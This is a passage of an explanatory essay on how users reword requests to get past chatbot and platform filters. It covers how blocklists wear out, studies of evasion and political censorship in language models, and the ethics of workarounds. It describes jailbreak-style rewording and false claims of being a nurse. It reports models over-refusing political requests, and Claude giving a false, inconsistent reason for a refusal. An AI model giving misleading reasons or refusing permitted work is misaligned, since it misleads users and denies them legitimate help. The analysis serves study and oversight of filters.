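- The number of requests checked and blocked, and the estimated share of all requests that break the rule
- The share of blocks that are correct, from a random sample, with its margin of error
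- The share of harmless requests blocked, the share of users with at least one wrong block, and the number of wrong blocks among the worst-affected users
- The share of rule-breaking requests missed, and how reviewers looked for them
- The number of extra wrong blocks for each extra catch at a slightly lower threshold
- The results of adaptive tests, including who the testers were, how many tries or hours they had, how often they succeeded and how many of the answers were useful
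- The number of tries that testers with harmless goals needed
- The number of blocks that users could appeal, the number they did appeal and the number the owner reversed, all for the same set of blocks
- The share of blocks followed by a reworded request, and what reviewers found in a sample of them
- Both error rates for different dialects and for texts about different groups, and refusal rates when only the user's description of themselves changes

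## Keeping a filter current while users adapt

The error rates an operator measures one month may not hold the next, because users change their wording in response to the filter.

### How a rule wears out

Suppose the furniture shop blocks "cot" and normalises spelling, so "c0t" no longer works. Shoppers notice when they try to get buying advice, and someone on a parents' forum suggests writing "boat" instead. Others copy it, the manager finds it in the log, and the shop adds "boat" to the list. The filter now also blocks customers who want a boat-shaped bookcase or curtains with boats on them. The parents switch to "canoe", and the shop has to find and block that too.

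The new entry gets worse with age even if nobody touches it. Shoppers who use the code soon hear that it has stopped working, but customers who want the bookcase have no reason to call it anything else. With invented figures, the monthly blocks might change like this:

| Month after the shop adds "boat" | Blocked requests for advice on cots | Blocked requests about boats | Blocks that are correct |
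|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Third | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Sixth | 2 | 10 | 17% |

The entry still blocks 12 messages in the sixth month, so a manager who only counts blocks may think it is working. After five rounds, the list blocks ordinary uses of five words, and the shoppers it was meant to stop are using a sixth.

A classifier can go through the same cycle. If staff label a batch of coded messages about boats for blocking and add no harmless messages about boats, the classifier learns to treat mentions of boats as suspicious.

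### What each round costs

A user needs only one wording that gets past the filter. Finding it can take many attempts, like those of the Roblox users who tried one variant after another, but sharing it takes seconds. The operator has to deal with every wording that works, including those it hasn't found, and each fix takes staff time and adds to over-blocking. However, the operator can see all the traffic and update the filter for every user at once. It can also search old logs for a newly discovered wording and close accounts that keep using it.

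These advantages help most against popular workarounds. If staff read 1,000 random messages a week, they will see a wording that appears in one message in 200 about five times in the first week, but one that appears in one message in 100,000 only about once in two years. Sharing a workaround therefore lets more people use it but shortens its life, while a private one can last for years. A furniture shop can tolerate that more easily than a company guarding information that a single person could use to do great harm.

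An operator also can't assume that a fix for one wording will cover similar ones. In June 2026, OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC reported a flaw in ChatGPT's image generation, but the researchers who had found the flaw said small changes still got past the safeguards, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026).

A developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves gives up nearly all these advantages, because it cannot see their requests or update their copies.

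### Respelt tags on Instagram

The best-known study of the cycle over several years is *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016), which examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Instagram had blocked searches for some tags used by communities that promote eating disorders and put warnings on others. Users respelt the restricted tags, and the respellings became more complex over time. Communities that used them showed 15% to 30% more participation and support. Georgia Tech's own account of the research, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), adds that self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide came up more often in posts with altered tags than in the wider community.

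In a follow-up study, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analyzed more than two million Instagram posts. Altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals. Newcomers used the most extreme ones, and those who did tended to stay active longer. Posts with more heavily altered spellings also got more likes. By then, altered spellings probably marked users as members of the community as well as getting them past the restrictions, so lifting the restrictions might not have ended the practice.

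According to the full headline of the university's article, banning words makes things worse. The studies don't establish that, because they had no similar community that Instagram left alone for comparison. People with a passing interest may have given up when the usual tags stopped working, which would make the remaining posts look more extreme on average even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Researchers also can't tell from the posts how many people never came across the material because a search returned nothing. There is much stronger evidence that the restrictions failed to break up the communities.

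Chancellor suggested keeping the tags searchable but showing links to help organisations first, and having the search box suggest terms about recovery. This would give users less reason to invent spellings, and the help would appear under the words people type. But it would leave the harmful posts easier to find, and the studies didn't test whether the help would make up for that.

*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who communicate through pictures and sounds that a text filter doesn't check. Innocent images can acquire a coded meaning after a cultural event, so a list of suspicious images would go out of date, just as a list of banned words does. It would also flag posts from people who had never heard of the code.

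### Adapting to rules that may not exist

Users also adapt to rules they only believe exist. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) studied 200,913 Chinese-language film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The creators often alter sensitive words in the captions but leave them unchanged in their narration.

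Zhao used GPT-4o to find altered words, checked the results by hand and built a dictionary of 2,067 terms. About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Creators altered words about killing at the highest rate, which was still only 5.5%. The true amount of alteration is higher, because the dictionary covers only words in which creators had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters.

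Users seem to alter many words because of rumours. A Douyin vice-president said it was only a rumour that users had to write "rice" for "money". Chinese advertising law forbids sellers to call a product "the best" or "the first", but the vice-president said Douyin's limits on such absolute claims applied only to e-commerce. Yet creators disguised these words more than 10,000 times in a collection of videos where Zhao could detect an advert in only 498.

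Zhao couldn't inspect the platforms' rules, but ran a sample of captions through two commercial tools that creators use to look for risky words. Together the tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and most of the words they flagged were ones creators hadn't altered. Neither tool is a platform's own filter, so the results show that people disagree about the rules but not who is right. An executive's denial doesn't settle that either. Creators may have good reason to distrust it if their audiences have shrunk without explanation.

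The alteration rate was about 1.3 percentage points lower in videos with an embedded advert, after allowing for caption length and differences between channels. Zhao had expected creators with a sponsor to be more cautious, because they had more to lose. But creators altered superlatives and similar words more often in videos with adverts (3.0%) than in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day (2.2%). For words about the police, the rate was 1.3% with adverts and 3.3% without. Sponsored creators thus took more care over a published rule and less over some of the unpublished ones. Zhao can't explain why they took less care over the unpublished rules, and the comparison rests on a few hundred videos from 26 channels.

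The dictionary contains hardly any disguised political names. Zhao suspects that creators avoid those subjects completely. So an operator that finds few workarounds on a subject can't conclude that its rule causes no trouble there, because users may have stopped raising the subject.

A substitute in the log may also be a habit from another platform rather than an attempt to evade the operator's filter. Zhao collected the captions from YouTube, but the creators probably learnt to alter them for Douyin. Similarly, someone who types "unalive" to a chatbot may be used to writing for TikTok. An operator that counts such messages as evasion will overestimate how many users are trying to get around its filter.

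### Whether filtering deters anyone

Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, offer little support for the hope that users will eventually stop trying and leave the filter with less to do. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, each with 100,000 users.

In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only if a user had reported it and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. This reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people had read the comments before anyone reported them. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as users wrote them and hid those above a threshold. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. In both trials, the researchers found no significant change in how often people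 visited or how much they read or posted, including how much offensive content they posted.

Nextdoor chose at random which users would have offensive content hidden from them, not which users would have their own posts hidden. The trials therefore test whether people who see less abuse write less of it, and are weak evidence about how authors respond when a platform hides their posts. The trials could also easily have missed a moderate effect, such as a fall of a fifth in offensive commenting. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that the trials could reliably detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations, but so few users wrote offensive comments that, going by the published averages, this corresponds to a change of roughly half.

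Grüning and Katsaros discuss a study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), which found that people became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one of their comments and notified them. The study found no significant effect when Facebook hid a comment without notice. In a trial on Twitter, asking people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it made them less likely to send it and reduced their later offensive posts.

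A filter meant to deter should therefore tell people that it has acted and which rule it applied. The notice will also prompt some of them to reword, so it is most useful where many users would accept the rule once they knew about it. A filter meant only to protect readers can work without changing anyone's behaviour, but the operator can't expect people to stop posting offensive material and has to plan to maintain the filter for as long as the rule exists. Chatbots have less room to filter silently, because a user who gets no answer notices at once.

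### Is it an arms race?

In InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, describes a game of cat and mouse in which people respond to each new defence by finding new ways around it. This description fits people with a lasting reason to keep trying, such as spammers, members of a committed community, and researchers whose job is to find flaws, but it fits most chatbot users less well.

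Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs of escalation in a collection of more than two million chatbot conversations. They counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if an automatic tool rated the user's side as toxic, and as a successful one if it rated the model's side as toxic too. They compared about 104,000 conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length and variety of vocabulary. Jailbreak attempts hardly differed from ordinary conversations. The largest difference was in length, but a message from a successful attempt would be longer than an ordinary one only about 60% of the time.

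Users' messages did not become more complex or more toxic over time. The answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to an update by OpenAI. These findings come from one collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they can't show what people do with current models.

A more basic problem is that the measures can miss simple ways around a filter. Replacing "boat" with "canoe" makes the shop's list out of date but leaves the message just as complex as before. Using the toxicity score to identify jailbreak attempts also wrongly includes angry customers who swear and misses polite requests for something dangerous. The study is reasonable evidence that ordinary users weren't developing ever more sophisticated methods, but they may still have been replacing one simple method with another.

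The cycle of evasion and blocking often slows or stops. A substitute may become an ordinary word, as "unalive" has begun to do in speech. A filter that blocks "unalive" then interferes with ordinary conversation about death, and the operator has no reason to treat the word differently from "dead".

Users may also leave. Most people in Kireyev's study sent nothing more in the conversation after a refusal. When Reddit banned several prominent communities in 2015, hate speech fell among the users who stayed, according to research that Grüning and Katsaros cite. That is a gain for Reddit, but the finding doesn't show what the users who left posted elsewhere.

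The operator may instead relax the rule. AOL dropped its ban on "breast" after a few days of protest, and Anthropic's narrower biology rules removed most of the diversions that had annoyed people with everyday questions. But operators don't always relax a rule when users want them to. OpenAI planned an adult mode for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations. According to InternetUA, OpenAI postponed the launch in early spring 2026 after its wellbeing advisers warned that users could become emotionally dependent.

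On social media, a substitute word has to stay readable to other people, so the operator can learn it too. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* tries to measure this readability limit. But a user can explain a code only to a chatbot, and that code may never appear on a forum.

But a user in a private chat has no audience to impress with odder spellings, and no newcomers copy those spellings to fit in. Instagram also couldn't stop its users from understanding one another, while a chatbot's operator controls the model that reads the messages. The operator can retrain the model, check its answers or remove the recalled cot from the catalogue.

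### A maintenance routine

Each rule should have a written purpose, an owner and an expiry date, after which it lapses unless someone renews it. A blocklist entry for "hookup" stopped posts to an internet history mailing list for years. Someone might have removed it much sooner if keeping it had required a justification every six months.

Once a week, the owner can look for new substitutes in requests that users reworded after a block, public discussions of the filter, and a random sample of allowed messages. Each candidate then needs the usual check against past messages. If 90 out of 100 matches are about bookcases, the owner shouldn't list the word alone. The owner could instead list a longer phrase, or label the coded and ordinary messages and use them to train a classifier.

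A new rule should first run in log-only mode, where it records matches but blocks nothing. Developers can then see which legitimate requests it would have blocked before it affects any customers. This doesn't show how users will respond, because the rule hasn't blocked anything yet.

The operator therefore needs to measure both wrong blocks and misses twice after each change, once within days and again about a month later. If shoppers have switched from "boat" to "canoe", the drop in logged blocks will look like success, but a sample of allowed messages will show that the filter is still missing the same kind of message in new wording. The samples also have to be large enough. If a change raises the share of wrong blocks from 20% to 30%, comparing 100 blocks from before with 100 from after would miss the difference more often than not, while comparing 400 of each would usually detect it.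 Staff should also rerun the old tests.

The operator can retire a rule by returning it to log-only mode and having reviewers read the messages it would have stopped. If the rule covers a dangerous subject, the operator can send those messages to a slower, more accurate check instead of letting them through unchecked. Retired entries belong in the test set, because users may try an old substitute again once it works again.

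The shop's rule about cots should expire when the recall ends. The manager can then delete "cot" and all its substitutes from the filter together, and should tell customers that the word is allowed again. Otherwise, some will keep writing "boat" when they mean "cot".

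## When is it wrong to get around a filter?

While the recall lasts, a parent who types "c0t" breaks the furniture shop's rule. Whether the parent does anything wrong depends on what the rule is for, whom the workaround could hurt and what users owe the people who run a filter. The argument in the parent's favour runs as follows:

1. Only the harm that a block prevents can justify it.
2. Answering this request would do no harm.
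3. The workaround harms nobody else.
4. The workaround is therefore permissible.

### Testing the premises

An operator can have good reasons for a block that prevents no harm. A company might sell primary schools a homework helper and promise that it will stick to schoolwork. A pupil who gets it to discuss horror films hurts nobody, but the schools chose the product because of that promise. A shop's insurer might insist that only trained staff give advice about recalled goods. A court might forbid anyone to name a child witness, and a chatbot's operator has to obey.

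These reasons don't all bind the user equally. The insurer's contract binds the shop, not the parent, though the parent has some reason to respect it. If the manager never meant to keep people from the returns form, the parent isn't working against any of the shop's aims and would presumably get permission by asking.

The first premise also applies to each block separately, while an operator has to judge the rule as a whole. If a reseller could do enough harm, the shop may reasonably block everyone who asks how to take a cot apart, because it can't tell the parents from the reseller. But the parents know their own plans, which gives them a reason to get around the block that the shop could never act on, though how good that reason is depends on how well they judge the risk.

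People misjudge risk, especially when they want something. Suppose 10,000 people each decide that their own request is harmless, and all but ten are right. Those ten mistakes would do almost no harm if the requests were for violence in a short story, but they could kill people if the requests were about a safe dose of a medicine. For information that could help someone kill thousands, even one mistake in 10,000 is too many, so a user's confidence should carry little weight.

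Whether the workaround harms anyone else depends mostly on what the user does afterwards. A parent who types "c0t" once affects almost nobody. If the parent posts the trick on a forum, the reseller can use it too, and the shop may add a broader rule that blocks other customers, as it did when it added "boat" to its list. Reporting the mistaken block to the shop would help other parents without helping the reseller.

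### The case against the user

Getting around a filter breaks a promise, because users have agreed to the company's policies, and all the policies that Gao and colleagues read forbid it. The usual reply is that users can't negotiate these terms, that companies don't publish their lists of blocked words, and that few policies let users appeal a block.

The reply weakens the promise but doesn't cancel it. Someone who dislikes one image generator's terms can often use another, but a patient whose clinic answers messages only through a chatbot has no such choice. It also matters whether the user knew the rule. Someone who reads that a tool won't depict real people and then disguises a politician's name has broken a term they understood, but the parent had no way of knowing that "cot" was blocked.

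Another objection is that a filter works only if people don't exempt themselves from it. That is true of taxes, because the money runs out if everyone decides that their own share won't be missed. But a filter would still stop every harmful request if everyone got around it only when doing so was harmless, and judged this correctly.

The objection still has some force because people judge badly and because harmless workarounds hide harmful ones. If ten of 100 reworded requests in a month are dangerous, a reviewer can find them in an afternoon. If harmless users add another 9,900 reworded requests, only one in 1,000 is dangerous. The operator is partly to blame for this because it blocked the harmless users.

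Some workarounds also involve lying. Writing "c0t" or "baby's bed" doesn't, because the parent is still asking the same question about the same thing. A customer who falsely claims to be a safety inspector is lying even if only a machine reads the message, because the operator has set up the machine to rely on such claims. Such lies also affect honest people, because operators will stop believing nurses if most people who say they are nurses turn out not to be.

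### Disobedience, evasion and obfuscation

Political philosophers distinguish several ways of breaking a rule. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The person accepts the legal consequences. Conscientious refusal is a refusal to obey an order, normally with the authorities' knowledge. When someone can hide the refusal, Rawls calls it "conscientious evasion", and his example is secretly breaking a law that required people to return escaped slaves.

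A secret workaround can't be civil disobedience, because the person using it isn't appealing to anyone. Nobody at the shop will know about "c0t" unless they read the log. Most workarounds aren't conscientious evasion either. The parent, for example, wants a form and isn't acting on a principle. But it is conscientious evasion when a citizen disguises a question about a massacre because they think the ban on discussing it is unjust.

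Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, was writing about the laws of a nearly just democracy, not a company's rules. His conditions for civil disobedience, which include a serious injustice and failed attempts at normal redress, would be far too strict for a parent who respells a noun. Another of his conditions applies better to filters. If several groups have equally good grounds for disobedience but would damage just institutions by all acting at once, Rawls thinks they should coordinate so that each gets a fair chance. Nurses, teachers and novelists may similarly each deserve an exception to a filter, but if they all use disguised wording, the operator can't distinguish them from other users. Agreed exceptions, such as verified access for a profession, would serve them better.

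Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's *Obfuscation* (2015) discusses a practice more similar to getting around a filter. Obfuscation means adding confusing or misleading information to frustrate surveillance. For example, a browser tool can send decoy searches so that a search engine can't tell which ones the user meant. Brunton and Nissenbaum consider the objections that this is dishonest, wastes resources, and takes advantage of people who comply. Their defence relies heavily on unequal power, since people who can't see what a company does with their data, and can't realistically refuse, may have no better way to protect themselves.

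This defence covers only some workarounds, because people obfuscate to keep something of their own, while people who get around a filter usually want something from the operator. It fits best when the operator requires personal information it has no good reason to want, such as a user's profession before its chatbot will explain contraception. It doesn't cover the reseller, because the buyer of the recalled cot knows even less than the shop does.

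### Five everyday cases

Whether it is wrong to get around a filter can depend on the worst likely misuse, whether the user keeps the method private, whether the workaround involves deception, what alternatives are available, and whether the rule-maker had the right to make the rule. The judgements about the cases below are moral ones, and no experiment could confirm them.

The parent with the recalled cot does nothing wrong by typing "c0t" to get past the filter. The parent only receives a returns form, the wording is honest, and the shop wants the cot back. If the manager wanted staff to handle all returns, the parent should ring the shop instead, but trying "c0t" first would be a trivial fault.

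It is fine for a novelist to get a murder, a threat or a battle past a filter by truthfully explaining that the scene is fiction. The same explanation doesn't justify asking for working instructions for a weapon, because the story doesn't need them and they would work just as well outside the novel. A useful test is whether the answer would be dangerous if someone copied it out of the manuscript.

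A teenager who rewords a question about contraception or puberty also does nothing wrong in most settings. Schools and parents have some authority over what a child-safe product discusses, but the teenager has a strong interest in knowing about their own body. A doctor or health service may be a better source, though some teenagers can't consult one without their family finding out. Claiming to be an adult is more serious, because it also removes protections unrelated to the question. Rewording is wrong if the teenager wants methods of self-harm or extreme dieting, because the block then protects the person asking, and their assurance that there is no risk is very weak evidence.

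A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is dangerous does nothing wrong by truthfully giving their profession or using clinical language. In an emergency, a poisons service or drug reference would be safer than a chatbot, which can be wrong. Posting the wording that got past the filter online is much worse than using it, since a person in crisis could copy it.

Someone who falsely claims to be a nurse to get the answer a nurse would get is usually in the wrong. If the information is on the leaflet in every medicine packet, the lie does little damage beyond making real nurses slightly less credible. For more dangerous information, the lie defeats the one check that separated professionals from everyone else. Forging a certificate to enter a verified access program is worse, because the operator and honest applicants have both relied on the check. Asking a chatbot to play a nurse in a story isn't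 lying, because the user makes no claim about who they are.

### Measuring political censorship

Whether the rule-maker has the right to make the rule matters most when a government decides what a chatbot may discuss. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five others on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question 100 times.

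When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The other models refused at most 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain all of it. The study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, but rules written for this purpose probably had some effect.

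However, a model may refuse a prompt about China for reasons that aren't political. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 sensitive prompts about China. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. The researchers therefore distinguish "global" censorship, which models from many companies share, from "local" censorship by a particular developer. They collected about 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 refused or answered with a stock official statement, after discarding those that any of three American models treated as unsafe. R1 behaved this way even when people ran it on their own computers, so the restriction was in the model itself and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

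Total refusal rates can hide this kind of difference. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of the English material taken from Wikipedia articles, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4%. But DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each group of models explicitly refused.

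| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The activity was the same each time, so its danger can't explain the gap. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion (60% against 33%), even when the organisers supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors removed calls to gather more readily than complaints. But the models also refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three that completed the task labelled 95% of this criticism harmless to public order, in the sense that it organised nobody.

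The form of the restriction depended on the language. In Chinese, 23% of political answers avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only refusals would miss these evasive answers. Rewording the request got past many of the refusals, so the restriction probably hinders ordinary users more than determined ones.

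Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for restrictions that a user might not notice. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had removed. The model gave no answer on 12 topics. On another 72, its written reasoning used words from the topic but its final answer used none of them. The figure of 72 is approximate because an answer that paraphrased the topic could be counted as omitting it.

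Political filters also block people who aren't asking about politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Overall, models from Chinese companies refused in only 18 of 23,736 attempts. An analyst who rewords a refused question is in the same position as the parent with the cot.

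### Restrictions that cross borders

American models show some of the same pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek. One of the models was from Meta, whose moderation decisions the Board reviews. The Board sent requests in English from Australia in March 2026, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so the results reflect the models' own refusals. The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and satirical limericks about authorities in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, and 34% of those about authorities in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey.

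General caution about those five countries doesn't explain the difference. When the Board asked for opinions on the same authorities, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. Local law can't explain everything either, because Taiwan protects free speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and limericks. The test covered only ten places, so one unusual case matters. The Board's figures for individual models also conflict. It says Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but one of its tables gives the model a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan.

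*AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives the Board's example of a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia. Chinese and Saudi laws don't apply to that person, but the chatbot may behave as if they did.

The Board couldn't determine the cause, but training data is one possibility. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a study in *Nature*, found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. It also found Chinese state media in training data. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports similar patterns across 37 countries. According to ABC News, the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

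*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reports signs of this effect in every model tested, and warns that it extends domestic censorship to Chinese speakers abroad. Users who get a slanted answer have no block to get around, and often no reason to suspect they should ask again.

### State censorship and safety rules

Safety rules and censorship rules can produce the same refusal, but they often differ in what triggers it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Chinese models refused questions about the Tiananmen massacre however people framed them, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as requests became more extreme. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but 18% of requests involving criticism of China that also appears in mainstream reporting. Compliance fell by less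 than ten percentage points for ten of the 19 models in that test.

These patterns help identify censorship, but they don't settle whether a rule is legitimate. The shop's word list also blocks a topic regardless of danger, but it isn't state censorship. It matters more whom the rule protects and whether the public can read and challenge it. A court order that hides a child witness's name protects the child, and lawyers can contest it. A ban on discussing a massacre mainly protects the government responsible, and people who challenge it may go to prison. Under the human rights law that the Oversight Board applies, laws against criticising the authorities are incompatible with free expression.

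A citizen who disguises a question about a censored event does nothing wrong, even if they lie about why they are asking, because the answer hurts no one, the government has no right to keep it from them, and they can't openly ask for an exception. The company may have to obey the censorship law, but that doesn't make the law just. Rawls separates whether a person has a right to disobey from whether it is wise to do so. The operator may log the question and pass it to the police, so a justified workaround can still be dangerous. Publishing the method is a harder choice, because it may help other citizens but also help censors close the gap.

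### Researchers who test filters

Much of this evidence comes from people outside the companies. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested whether rewording a request could get past a refusal. On a strict reading, most companies' terms would forbid such tests. A security researcher who runs them to find a flaw has a good purpose but may obtain dangerous answers. The work is justified if the researcher tests no more than necessary, keeps harmful output private, involves no other user's data and tells the company before publishing. Drawing attention to a weak filter doesn't justify publishing a working method for obtaining weapons information. If a company ignores a report, the researcher can still disclose that the flaw exists without publishing the method.

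Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that the threat of bans and lawsuits discourages this kind of research. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules (a legal safe harbor), and to protect them from account suspension (a technical safe harbor). Companies already gave some researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues objected that this lets a company favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. They suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. It is plausible that these threats discourage research, but the size of the effect is unknown because there is no record of the studies that researchers never began.

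Campaigners had hoped that research on AI bias and similar problems would be exempted from US copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group proposed standard reports for AI flaws, wider disclosure programs with legal protection, and a way to send one report to every company whose model might share the flaw.

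A safe harbor can depend on a person's conduct instead of their job title. The company can check whether the person limited their tests, reported the flaw and kept the output private, so an independent researcher can qualify without a university post. The safe harbor shouldn't protect everyone who claims to be a researcher, because that would reward false claims, just as a filter does if it accepts every user's claim to be a nurse.

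### What operators owe

A penalty for typing "c0t" would punish the parent for correcting the shop's mistake. The operator wrote the rule, hid its wording and blocked a request it had no reason to stop, so the parent has little obligation to obey it. Respelling a word can justify reviewing a conversation, but it shouldn't count as an offence by itself. Penalties are easier to justify for people who forge credentials, sell working methods or keep trying to obtain information that could kill many people. In the last case, an operator may reasonably suspend the account before investigating, provided that a person reviews the suspension quickly and can restore the account.

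Users also deserve a true reason for a refusal. In the Oversight Board's test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a protest flyer about President Erdoğan of Turkey. It once said that the refusal applied to any political figure "regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who believed this reason would conclude that Anthropic had a neutral policy and that rewording the request would be unfair to the company.

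The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country involved. It also wants them to publish how they respond to government demands, and to warn businesses that build products on their models. Meta has told users since 2024 when it removes a post because of a government request, so such notices are practical for posts. They are harder when training data has shaped a chatbot's answers, because the company may not know that anything is wrong. The company can find out by running Liu and colleagues' test on its own model, changing only the country in each request.

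Over-blocking may also lead people to ignore filters. A user who never asks for anything harmful sees only wrong blocks, however accurate the filter is for everyone else. After a few, that user has good reason to treat the next block as another mistake. If that block concerns a dangerous combination of medicines, and the notice looks the same as the one about cots, the user may reword the question and act on the answer.

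No experiment described here has measured whether wrong blocks teach people to get around correct ones. The comments about Sora show that people treat a filter as a puzzle, but not that wrong blocks are the reason. An operator could test this by correcting known wrong blocks for a random half of its users and keeping the old filter for the rest for a few weeks. It could then count how often each group tries to get around blocks that reviewers judge correct. Until someone runs such a test, the operator can at least use a distinct notice for blocks that protect the user's own safety, and avoid showing it for harmless questions, such as those about returning a cot.
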